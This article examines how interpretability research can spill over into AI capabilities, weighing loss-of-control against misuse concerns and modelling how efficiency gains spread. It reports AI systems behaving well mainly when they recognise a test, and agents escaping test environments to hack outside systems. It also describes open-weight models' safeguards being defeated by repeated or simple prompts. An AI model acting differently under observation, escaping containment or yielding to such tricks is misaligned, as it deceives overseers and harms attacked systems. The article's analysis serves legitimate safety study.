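# How misalignment and misuse concerns change the judgment of capability spillover from interpretability research

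## Interpretability, its side effects on capabilities, and two kinds of AI danger

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Many interpretability researchers hope to make AI safer, but their findings can also help make a model stronger or cheaper to run. Researchers disagree about how worrying this is, partly because they already disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Some mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control, while others mainly fear that people will misuse them, and a finding that seems harmless to the first group can seem dangerous to the second.

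### What interpretability researchers do

Developers of a large AI model choose how to train it but do not specify everything it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces good outputs, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why it gives one answer rather than another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They think this gap matters for safety because tests of outward behaviour can miss sophisticated failures, such as a model deceiving its testers.

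In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes interpretability work at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded and runs. Researchers there use sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. They call these combinations features, and found more than 30 million in one medium-sized commercial model. They can also turn a feature up or down. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. More recent work traces chains of features. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" then activates a feature for Austin.

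Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used these methods to check whether the model was misaligned, that is, whether it pursued aims that its developers or users did not intend. Its researchers wrote 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to do wrong in its own interest, for instance by deleting audit files that recorded its misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for the release, reports misaligned actions in none of the 100. But in more than 80% of cases the model's written answer included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The model might behave well in general or only when it recognises a test, and the researchers could not tell which from the answers alone.

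So the researchers intervened inside the model. As a model processes text it computes, at each layer and for each word or fragment of a word, a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the model two short prompts, one stating that the assistant was undergoing testing and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

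*v* = *a*(testing) − *a*(conversation)

The result *v* is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that roughly represents "this is a test". The researchers then reran the scenarios, replacing the activations *h* at every position in the text with *h* − *αv* to push them in the opposite direction, where *α* sets the strength of the push. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took ten more from features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

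All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some also raised its rate of misaligned actions, from 0% to at most 8–9%. Most vectors produced rates between 0% and 5%. In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files, while the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted them. As a control, steering the model with equal force along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehavior is not a general effect of disturbing the model.

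The figure of about 8% should be read with caution because it is the highest rate among fourteen vectors on one set of scenarios, and the researchers tuned the steering strength by hand. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whatever they did. They also could not rule out that steering had simply damaged the model's reasoning somewhat. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without steering, which suggests that the newer model had improved. Still, the experiment established that part of the good score depended on the model recognising the test, which the researchers could not have learned from the score itself. Anthropic reports that its later model Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

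### How understanding a model can help to improve it

Capability spillover is a gain in AI's abilities or efficiency that results from research done for another purpose. It can be expected from interpretability because researchers who see which internal step goes wrong in a model may be able to repair it, and those who see which parts do nothing may be able to leave them out. The steering experiment changed a model's behaviour without retraining it, and the arithmetic it used is not specific to test awareness.

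How likely this is in practice depends on the kind of improvement. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates small adjustments to existing designs from discoveries that open up a new way of building models. It argues that interpretability probably does little for the adjustments, because engineers already test changes and check the scores too quickly for current interpretability tools to add much. It notes an exception, which is that tools that display how training is going often do speed up this cycle. The post is less certain that interpretability contributes little to new designs. It describes a hypothetical case in which an interpretability team publishes a result with implications for performance, and the rest of the field, which had treated interpretability as an academic curiosity, rushes to adopt it and finds it more productive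 than the old methods.

Even in that story, the damage is hard to measure. It should be compared with a world in which the team published nothing, where the same engineers might have made as much progress by other means. The author says they are not an expert, so the post is better evidence for the distinction than for the probabilities.

Interpretability research can also increase capabilities indirectly, and a commenter on the post considers this route the more important one. Promising technical results attract money, which funds a search for more capability. Amodei's essay contains a possible example. Mortgage lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions, so they cannot use models that nobody can explain. Interpretability might open that market, and Anthropic intends to exploit its interpretability work commercially. Sales to lenders would count as capability spillover only if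 the revenue went into stronger or cheaper models.

### Two accounts of how AI could do harm

Whether a spillover is dangerous depends on the threat model, which is an account of who or what causes the harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. The two threat models that matter here are loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI system, and misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. We can compare them by asking the same four questions about each.

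| | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | A misaligned AI system; no person need intend the harm | A person or group that wants to do harm and uses AI as a tool |
| With which systems? | The most capable ones, including models that a developer runs internally and has not released | Any system good enough for the purpose, including cheap or older ones |
| What has to happen first? | Training produces aims that nobody intended, tests fail to reveal them, and the system becomes able to get around human checks | A dangerous ability reaches a willing attacker at an affordable price, with safeguards that are absent or easy to bypass |
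| What would prevent it? | Ways to find and correct unintended aims, secure containment, and enough time to develop both | Safeguards, control over who has access, and enough time for defenders to repair weaknesses |

New evidence bearing on both concerns emerged in 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems on their own. The ChinaTechNews article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes these incidents and mentions similar reports from independent security researchers. Escaping a test environment falls far short of loss of control, in which people can no longer stop the system. But it is a failure of containment, which is one of the few safeguards that would still work if a developer had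 failed to notice a model's unintended aims.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned about the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI pointed out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that releasing a model with dangerous abilities in this way creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers asked again a few times and it complied.

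Within weeks, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, which may be a reason to discount the comparison a little, but AISI's experience with earlier open-weight models supports the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

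Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

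### The field in December 2026

A few developers build the AI systems at the frontier, the highest level of capability any AI system has reached. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles an index of capability from many tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record by 11 November. These companies do not release everything they build to the public. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because of its skill at hacking, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the frontier by some months.

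The number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, defines an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. By this method, on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI estimated that the general gap averaged four months over the first months of 2026.

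Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. GLM-5.2 got as far through AISI's simulated corporate network as Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 per run compared with about $85.

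These are gaps between public models. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the gap to the true frontier longer by an unknown amount. That possibility matters a good deal to people who worry about loss of control, since a system could be dangerous even if its developer has never released it. It matters less for misuse by outsiders, who need access to a model.

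### Where the two concerns part

Suppose interpretability researchers trace the workings of a mid-sized open-weight model and discover that half of its parameters do nothing useful. Without them, the model runs on an ordinary gaming computer and keeps all its skills, including hacking, but removing parameters in this way fails on the largest models. Someone who mainly fears loss of control would see little harm in publishing this, because it brings the leading developers no closer to new capabilities and the tracing method might help people who check models for unintended aims. Someone who mainly fears misuse would hesitate, because the finding lets people run a model with hacking skills on machines that no provider can monitor. Interpretability researchers openly discuss whether their work speeds up AI, but the judgment about misuse is partly an inference from AISI's and Anthropic's warnings,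 which are about releasing models.

Few people worry about only misalignment or only misuse. Amodei's essay discusses both and traces them to the same ignorance of what happens inside models. On that view, better interpretability could expose a tendency to deceive or seek power, and could also show what dangerous knowledge a model has and help block the tricks that extract it. Let *F* be the harm a finding does by advancing the frontier and *D* the harm it does by spreading existing abilities. Nearly everyone would count both, in a sum such as *wF* + (1 − *w*)*D*, but they disagree about the weight *w*. In the invented case, *F* is close to zero, so a person with *w* near 1 publishes and a person with *w* near 0 probably does not. Real findings are harder to judge because a single efficiency gain usually increases both *F* and *D*.

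## How one efficiency gain advances the frontier and lowers costs

A developer who learns to train a model with half the usual computation can get the same model for less money, or spend the saving on a bigger training run and get a better model. Other developers who learn the method have the same choice. Those who want to lead the field will train a better model, and those who only want a model that is good enough will keep the saving. So one finding can add to both kinds of harm, *F* and *D*.

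### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both uses with a simple model. Researchers call the arithmetic operations that training takes "compute". Let *i* be the money that an actor invests in training compute, and *p* the performance of the resulting model, for instance its accuracy at predicting text. Then

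*p* = *g*(*i*, *t*)

where *g* stands for the technology available in year *t*. Chips become cheaper and algorithms improve, so *g* rises over time at every level of investment.

The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given investment buys. Both effects come from the same change in *g*, so they normally occur together, except on tasks where performance has reached a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method does almost nothing for the leaders on that task but can still help everyone else catch up.

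Pilz and colleagues then follow three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, invest significantly but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small groups. Suppose a capability X appears once performance passes a certain threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, the secondary actor reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large investor has moved on to something more powerful.

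The critical period is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to many actors. If the capability is dangerous, governments and defenders can use this time to prepare. Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the period ends even if the leader never shares its model, because others become able to train their own. They expect the period to be short in most cases.

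We can estimate the length of the critical period by assuming that efficiency improves by a constant factor *a* every year and that nobody's budget changes. An actor with 1/*k* of the leader's budget then has to wait ln *k* / ln *a* years for efficiency to make up the difference. With a thousandth of the budget, the wait is 6.3 years if *a* = 3 and 3 years if *a* = 10. Permanently faster progress therefore shortens the critical period. If budgets stay constant and everyone adopts a one-time improvement, the period stays the same length because every actor reaches the capability earlier by the same amount of time.

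### When the assumptions fail

That last result depends heavily on three assumptions that Pilz and colleagues start with: budgets are constant, all actors have equal access to improvements, and actors can use only models they have trained themselves. The paper later relaxes each assumption, and all three matter for judging a spillover.

Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A leader that keeps raising its investment pulls away from an actor that cannot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the long-run gap between a leader whose compute keeps growing exponentially and "meek" developers, who stay on a fixed budget and benefit only from shared progress. Whether the gap closes depends on the measure of capability. It eventually closes on any scale with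 an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, but it can persist or grow on some scales without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that much of the harm from some dangerous capabilities may come once a model passes a fixed threshold, for example when it can reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability. A developer on a fixed budget eventually reaches that threshold, however far ahead the leader is by then. But an attacker may also care about speed or the number of targets, and the leader's advantage on those measures can last.

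Access to improvements is unequal too. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A leader who keeps a method secret gets the performance effect without giving others the access effect, which lengthens the critical period. The method then spreads through leaks, employees who change jobs and other teams finding it themselves. Fogelson and colleagues add that secrecy slows followers but doesn't stop them, as long as some progress is still shared.

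Finally, many actors use models that they did not train. Once a developer releases a model's weights, or someone steals them, the critical period is over for anyone who has the weights and can run the model, regardless of how much an equivalent would have cost to train.

The critical period also matters to people who fear loss of control. Pilz and colleagues observe that even if a leading developer correctly judged a new model to be uncontrollable and never deployed it, falling costs would let more and more actors build such a model, until someone less careful built one.

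### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

The discussion so far has treated efficiency as a single number that is the same for everybody, but real methods often help large training runs more than small ones, or the reverse. Researchers measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to match an old method's result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function, *f*(*C*), where *C* is the number of operations the old method needs to reach some level of performance. The new method reaches the same level with *C*/*f*(*C*) operations.

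If an efficiency gain halves the computation needed at every scale (*f* = 2), a student whose run takes 10²³ operations and a company whose run takes 10²⁷ save the same proportion, though the company saves ten thousand times as much money.

Now take a gain that grows with scale:

*f*(*C*) = (*C*/10²³)^0.1

At 10²³ operations *f* equals 1, so the method needs as much computation as the old one, and in smaller runs it is worse. At 10²⁷ operations *f* is 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the company can match its old model with two fifths of the computation. If it still uses all 10²⁷ operations, it gets a model that would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁷ with the old method. This gain is larger than 2.5 because *f* increases with scale. The student gains nothing until some later improvement makes larger runs affordable.

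A gain can also shrink with scale. Suppose *f* is 10 at 10²³ operations and falls to 1 at 10²⁷. The student can now train the same model for a tenth of the cost, but the company is no better off.

Data filtering, which discards poor text before training, may be a real example of a fading gain. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on web text. One set of experiments compared a sample of about 670 million tokens (words or fragments of words) with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was limited but the best once there was enough of it. Large models could apparently learn something even from text too confusing for small models. Filtering also leaves less text to learn from, which matters more when computation is plentiful and data is scarce. But Mohri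 and colleagues predict that for a collection as large as 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text may not become the best choice until around 10³⁰ operations, which is far off, so frontier developers probably still benefit from filters.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes existing abilities cheaper without directly giving leading developers new ones, because the larger model must already have the abilities being taught. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Distillation may still help leading developers indirectly. According to the same post, there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

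### How many months a gain is worth

A gain of 2 sounds the same for everyone, but it is worth more time to an actor whose progress is slow. To see why, let *b* be the factor by which an actor's compute grows each year and *a* the factor by which general efficiency grows. The actor's effective compute, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, starts at *E* and after *t* years is *E*(*ab*)^*t*. If a capability requires effective compute *R*, the actor reaches it when

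*t* = ln(*R*/*E*) / (ln *a* + ln *b*)

A one-time gain multiplies *E* by *f*. That subtracts ln *f* from the numerator, so the date moves forward by

Δ*t* = ln *f* / (ln *a* + ln *b*)

Suppose a leader's compute grows 4.1 times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and efficiency grows 3 times a year. With *f* = 2, the leader arrives 0.693/(1.099 + 1.411) = 0.28 years sooner, or 3.3 months. An actor with a fixed amount of compute has *b* = 1, so ln *b* is zero and it arrives 0.693/1.099 = 0.63 years sooner, or 7.6 months. The leader gains less time because its resources grow so quickly that it would soon have made up a factor of two anyway. The critical period shrinks by the difference, 4.3 months.

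How much this shortening matters depends on the length of the original gap. Suppose the leader needs ten times its present effective compute to reach X, and the other actor has a hundredth of the leader's. Without the gain, the leader reaches X after 11 months and the other actor after 75, a gap of 64 months. The gain reduces the gap to 60 months. If the original gap were only six months, losing 4.3 months would be far more serious.

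The calculation holds only if both actors adopt the gain and neither has reached the capability yet. If the leader already has the capability, only the follower's date moves earlier, and the critical period shortens by the full 7.6 months. If the leader keeps the method secret, only the leader's date moves earlier, and the critical period lengthens by 3.3 months.

It also matters whether the gain depends on scale. The leader reaches X in a large run, and the follower, whose compute is fixed, reaches it years later in a small run, once general efficiency has improved enough. So *f* can differ between them even for the same capability. The table uses the same illustrative rates and assumes that the leader would otherwise need 10²⁷ operations and the follower 10²³.

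| Type of gain | *f* for the leader | *f* for the follower | Leader arrives sooner by | Follower arrives sooner by | Critical period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every scale | 2 | 2 | 3.3 months | 7.6 months | 4.3 months shorter |
| Grows with scale | 2.5 | 1 | 4.4 months | 0 | 4.4 months longer |
| Fades with scale | 1 | 10 | 0 | 25 months | 25 months shorter |

These dates are sensitive to the yearly growth in efficiency, which nobody knows well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of four to eight times a year and assumes, for lack of data, that the rate is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's post reviews many such estimates, and its best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At ten times a year, doubling efficiency saves the leader 2.2 months and the follower 3.6 months.

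Small experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that methods and data together improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. If a follower's efficiency grows that slowly, a one-time doubling gives it 18 months of progress.

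A follower with a fixed budget in dollars catches up a little sooner than one with a fixed amount of compute, because chips keep getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years. If efficiency also triples each year, the follower's delay falls from 7.6 months to 5.8.

### What past improvements did at different scales

Which way the critical period changes depends on which kind of gain is typical. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are relevant, though their findings seem at first to conflict.

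Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they used ablation, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying these gains together gives a predicted total of 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

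The researchers then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters with two designs: the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now standard, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Their fitted curves imply that *f* grows roughly as *C*^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. They estimate that the Transformer's gain reaches 352 at the scale of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² operations.

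The researchers also calculated the gain from dividing computation better between a larger model and more training text. Developers had been putting too much into model size. A better rule, called Chinchilla scaling after the model that introduced it, gave a further gain of a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. Smaller improvements brought the total to a factor of 3,360. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total they could explain. A factor of 6.5 between their total and the earlier estimate remains unexplained.

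The exact totals are very uncertain. Epoch AI's post objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the difference between the two fitted slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range. The two changes still account for most of the gain across those totals. The share could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each word, as a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that it also helps more at larger scales.

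They conclude that large developers have gained most from better algorithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic progress over the whole period may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to divide each model's performance among its training compute, progress shared by the whole field, its developer's skill and everything else. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the beginning and end of the period, while shared progress over the same period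 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15% (after adjustment for guessing) fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this drop. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better techniques do less to advance the frontier than to fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. They add that this can lower costs for malicious actors.

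The figures also have limits. The researchers had to rely on outside estimates of compute for large proprietary models, although their main results held without those estimates. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Finally, a developer's techniques may include distillation from a teacher model. As Epoch AI's post notes, the usual compute count omits the compute used to train the teacher, so the 50-fold fall may overstate how much an actor without a teacher could save.

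### How far the two findings fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "small". Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress at around 10^15 to 10^17 operations. Minitron 4B, one of the efficient small models in the other study, took 10^21.4 operations, which is within a factor of about five of what they treat as the scale of 2023. A model that is small by a large company's standards can be big enough to benefit from methods that do little for a student's experiment.

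The studies also differ in that Gundlach and colleagues ask how much computation a method saves at each scale, while Mertens and colleagues ask what explains the scores that models achieved. The Mertens regression assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, so shared progress adds the same 0.7 to the leader's result and the follower's. These results are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of a score divided by its distance from 100%. Compute contributed +2.9 at the frontier and −1.4 among the small models, which used less compute than their predecessors. Efficiency therefore accounts for a larger share of the improvement below the frontier, but this does not mean that any particular method helps small developers more.

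Mertens and colleagues' regression could also attribute to compute some gains that depended on a new method. When a method's benefit grows with scale, performance rises more steeply as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's scaling exponent was 39% larger than the LSTM's (0.093 against 0.067). A regression with one slope for all models attributes this extra steepness to compute. The models in Mertens and colleagues' sample appeared at least five years after the Transformer, so comparing them cannot show how much the switch from LSTMs contributed. They found no significant change in slope over the period they studied, which suggests that no comparable method arrived in those years.

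Training data may explain some of what remains. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data, but those changes affect the scores that Mertens and colleagues studied. In their own small training runs, Patel and Han found that better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs raised it by a factor of only 3.7. They suspect the gains from data fade in larger models, as Mohri and colleagues found for data filtering. They also think their experiment understates the gains from model design, because much of that work goes into making very large runs possible.

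Different kinds of method seem to favour different actors. Major changes of architecture have helped large runs most, while distillation, and probably some data techniques, help more below the frontier. For many smaller improvements, there is little evidence of a difference. These patterns may not continue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may have favoured large runs because developers were scaling up compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might work harder on methods for small runs.

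A new finding therefore has to be tested at more than one scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose gain grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Interpretability researchers who try an idea only on a small model could miss an effect at the frontier, or report a large saving that disappears there. The finding also has to be compared with the best current method. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but only a one-time factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

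### Training, running and adapting a model

The costs discussed above are training costs, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't pay. They pay only to run the model and adapt it to a task. A better training method doesn't help them until someone uses it to build and release another model.

Each answer a model produces has a running cost, which depends on the model's size and how much text it processes. A method can lower this cost without making training cheaper. Patel and Han give the example of a technique in Llama 3 that saves memory while the model is running and does not appear in their training figures. Developers can also spend more on training to reduce running costs. They train smaller models on far more text than the cheapest training run for the same performance would use, up to 100 times more according to Patel and Han, because smaller models are cheaper to run.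 A gain in training efficiency can therefore lower the price users pay.

Lower running costs can also advance the frontier. Reasoning models get better results by computing for longer, and developers now improve their models partly by running them on large numbers of practice problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made models much more expensive to run. If each step becomes cheaper, a leading developer can afford more steps, but Fogelson and colleagues report that the benefit of extra running time generally diminishes.

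Adapting a model means changing a trained model for a new purpose, usually with relatively little further training. Epoch AI's post gives a rough estimate that individual techniques applied after the main training run usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would have. A leading developer can apply such a technique to its newest model, and anyone with the weights of an older model can apply it to that model. Pilz and colleagues note that some companies also let customers adapt a model over the internet, but that these companies can still impose safeguards.

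These distinctions apply to the earlier hypothetical example, in which researchers discover that half the parameters of an open-weight model do nothing useful. If they can identify the useless half only after training, the model becomes cheaper to run, but the next one costs as much to train as before. If they also learn how to avoid creating the useless half, future training runs that can use the method become cheaper. The leaders would then gain too, unless the method failed at their scale.

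## What interpretability research has contributed to capabilities so far

The model with useless parameters was an invented example, but engineers have built on real findings about models' internals. The best-known case involves models' simple skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Most language models process text with attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what to look for, and compares it with the key of every earlier token. It then takes a weighted average of information from those tokens, giving most weight to the best matches. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

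*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this takes two heads. One in an early layer labels each token with the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the label "Ada". Another in a later layer then finds the label that matches the current token and copies the word carrying it. Anthropic's researchers proposed that this mechanism might account for most of a large model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. They had causal evidence for small models but only correlations for larger ones.

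*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the idea to investigate why state-space models were worse than Transformers at language. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. The researchers tested small models on two artificial tasks. The first was to recall which token had followed a special marker. The second was to read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then give the number that went with "a". Models with attention solved both perfectly. On the first task, two existing state-space designs scored 36% and 7%, where guessing scores 5%. On the second, they scored 86% and 78%.

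The researchers concluded that these designs had trouble remembering which token came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. They built a new layer, H3, to do both. One component holds recent tokens, and another can store a token for the rest of the sequence. H3 compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these components by other signals from the text. It scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

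It also did better on ordinary text. The table gives the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers | Attention throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 24.0 | 19.8 | – |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | – |
| Transformer | – | – | 20.6 |

Without any attention, H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two ordinary attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 points, but the older design with the same two layers beat the Transformer by 0.8. Larger H3 hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. That speed came from the fixed-size summary and from efficient programming of the chips, neither of which depended on knowing about induction heads.

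*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) made the artificial tasks harder and used them to design another replacement for attention. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. If that gain held at the frontier, it would save a leading developer about a month at the growth rates used earlier. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena's layers ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention. However, the researchers tested Hyena on language only at sizes below a billion parameters.

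These two papers alarmed some people who worry about loss of control. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* calls H3 a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. The post also says this type of architecture is unlikely to become the state of the art.

That prediction has turned out partly right. Hyena's descendants did best in genetics. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, an architecture trained with up to 40 billion parameters. It trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as optimised Transformers, and it is the basis of Evo 2, a DNA model that Ku and colleagues call state-of-the-art. At 7 billion parameters, the best StripedHyena 2 layout had a perplexity of 2.83 on DNA, better than the 3.09 for attention alone. So a design that drew partly on interpretability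 research probably advanced the frontier in one specialised field. Evo 2 has open weights and is among the models that *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studies.

Comparisons of this kind are sensitive to training settings. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compares Transformers with Hyena hybrids on DNA. Training the full Transformers kept failing until the researchers cut those models' learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, to a tenth of its original value.

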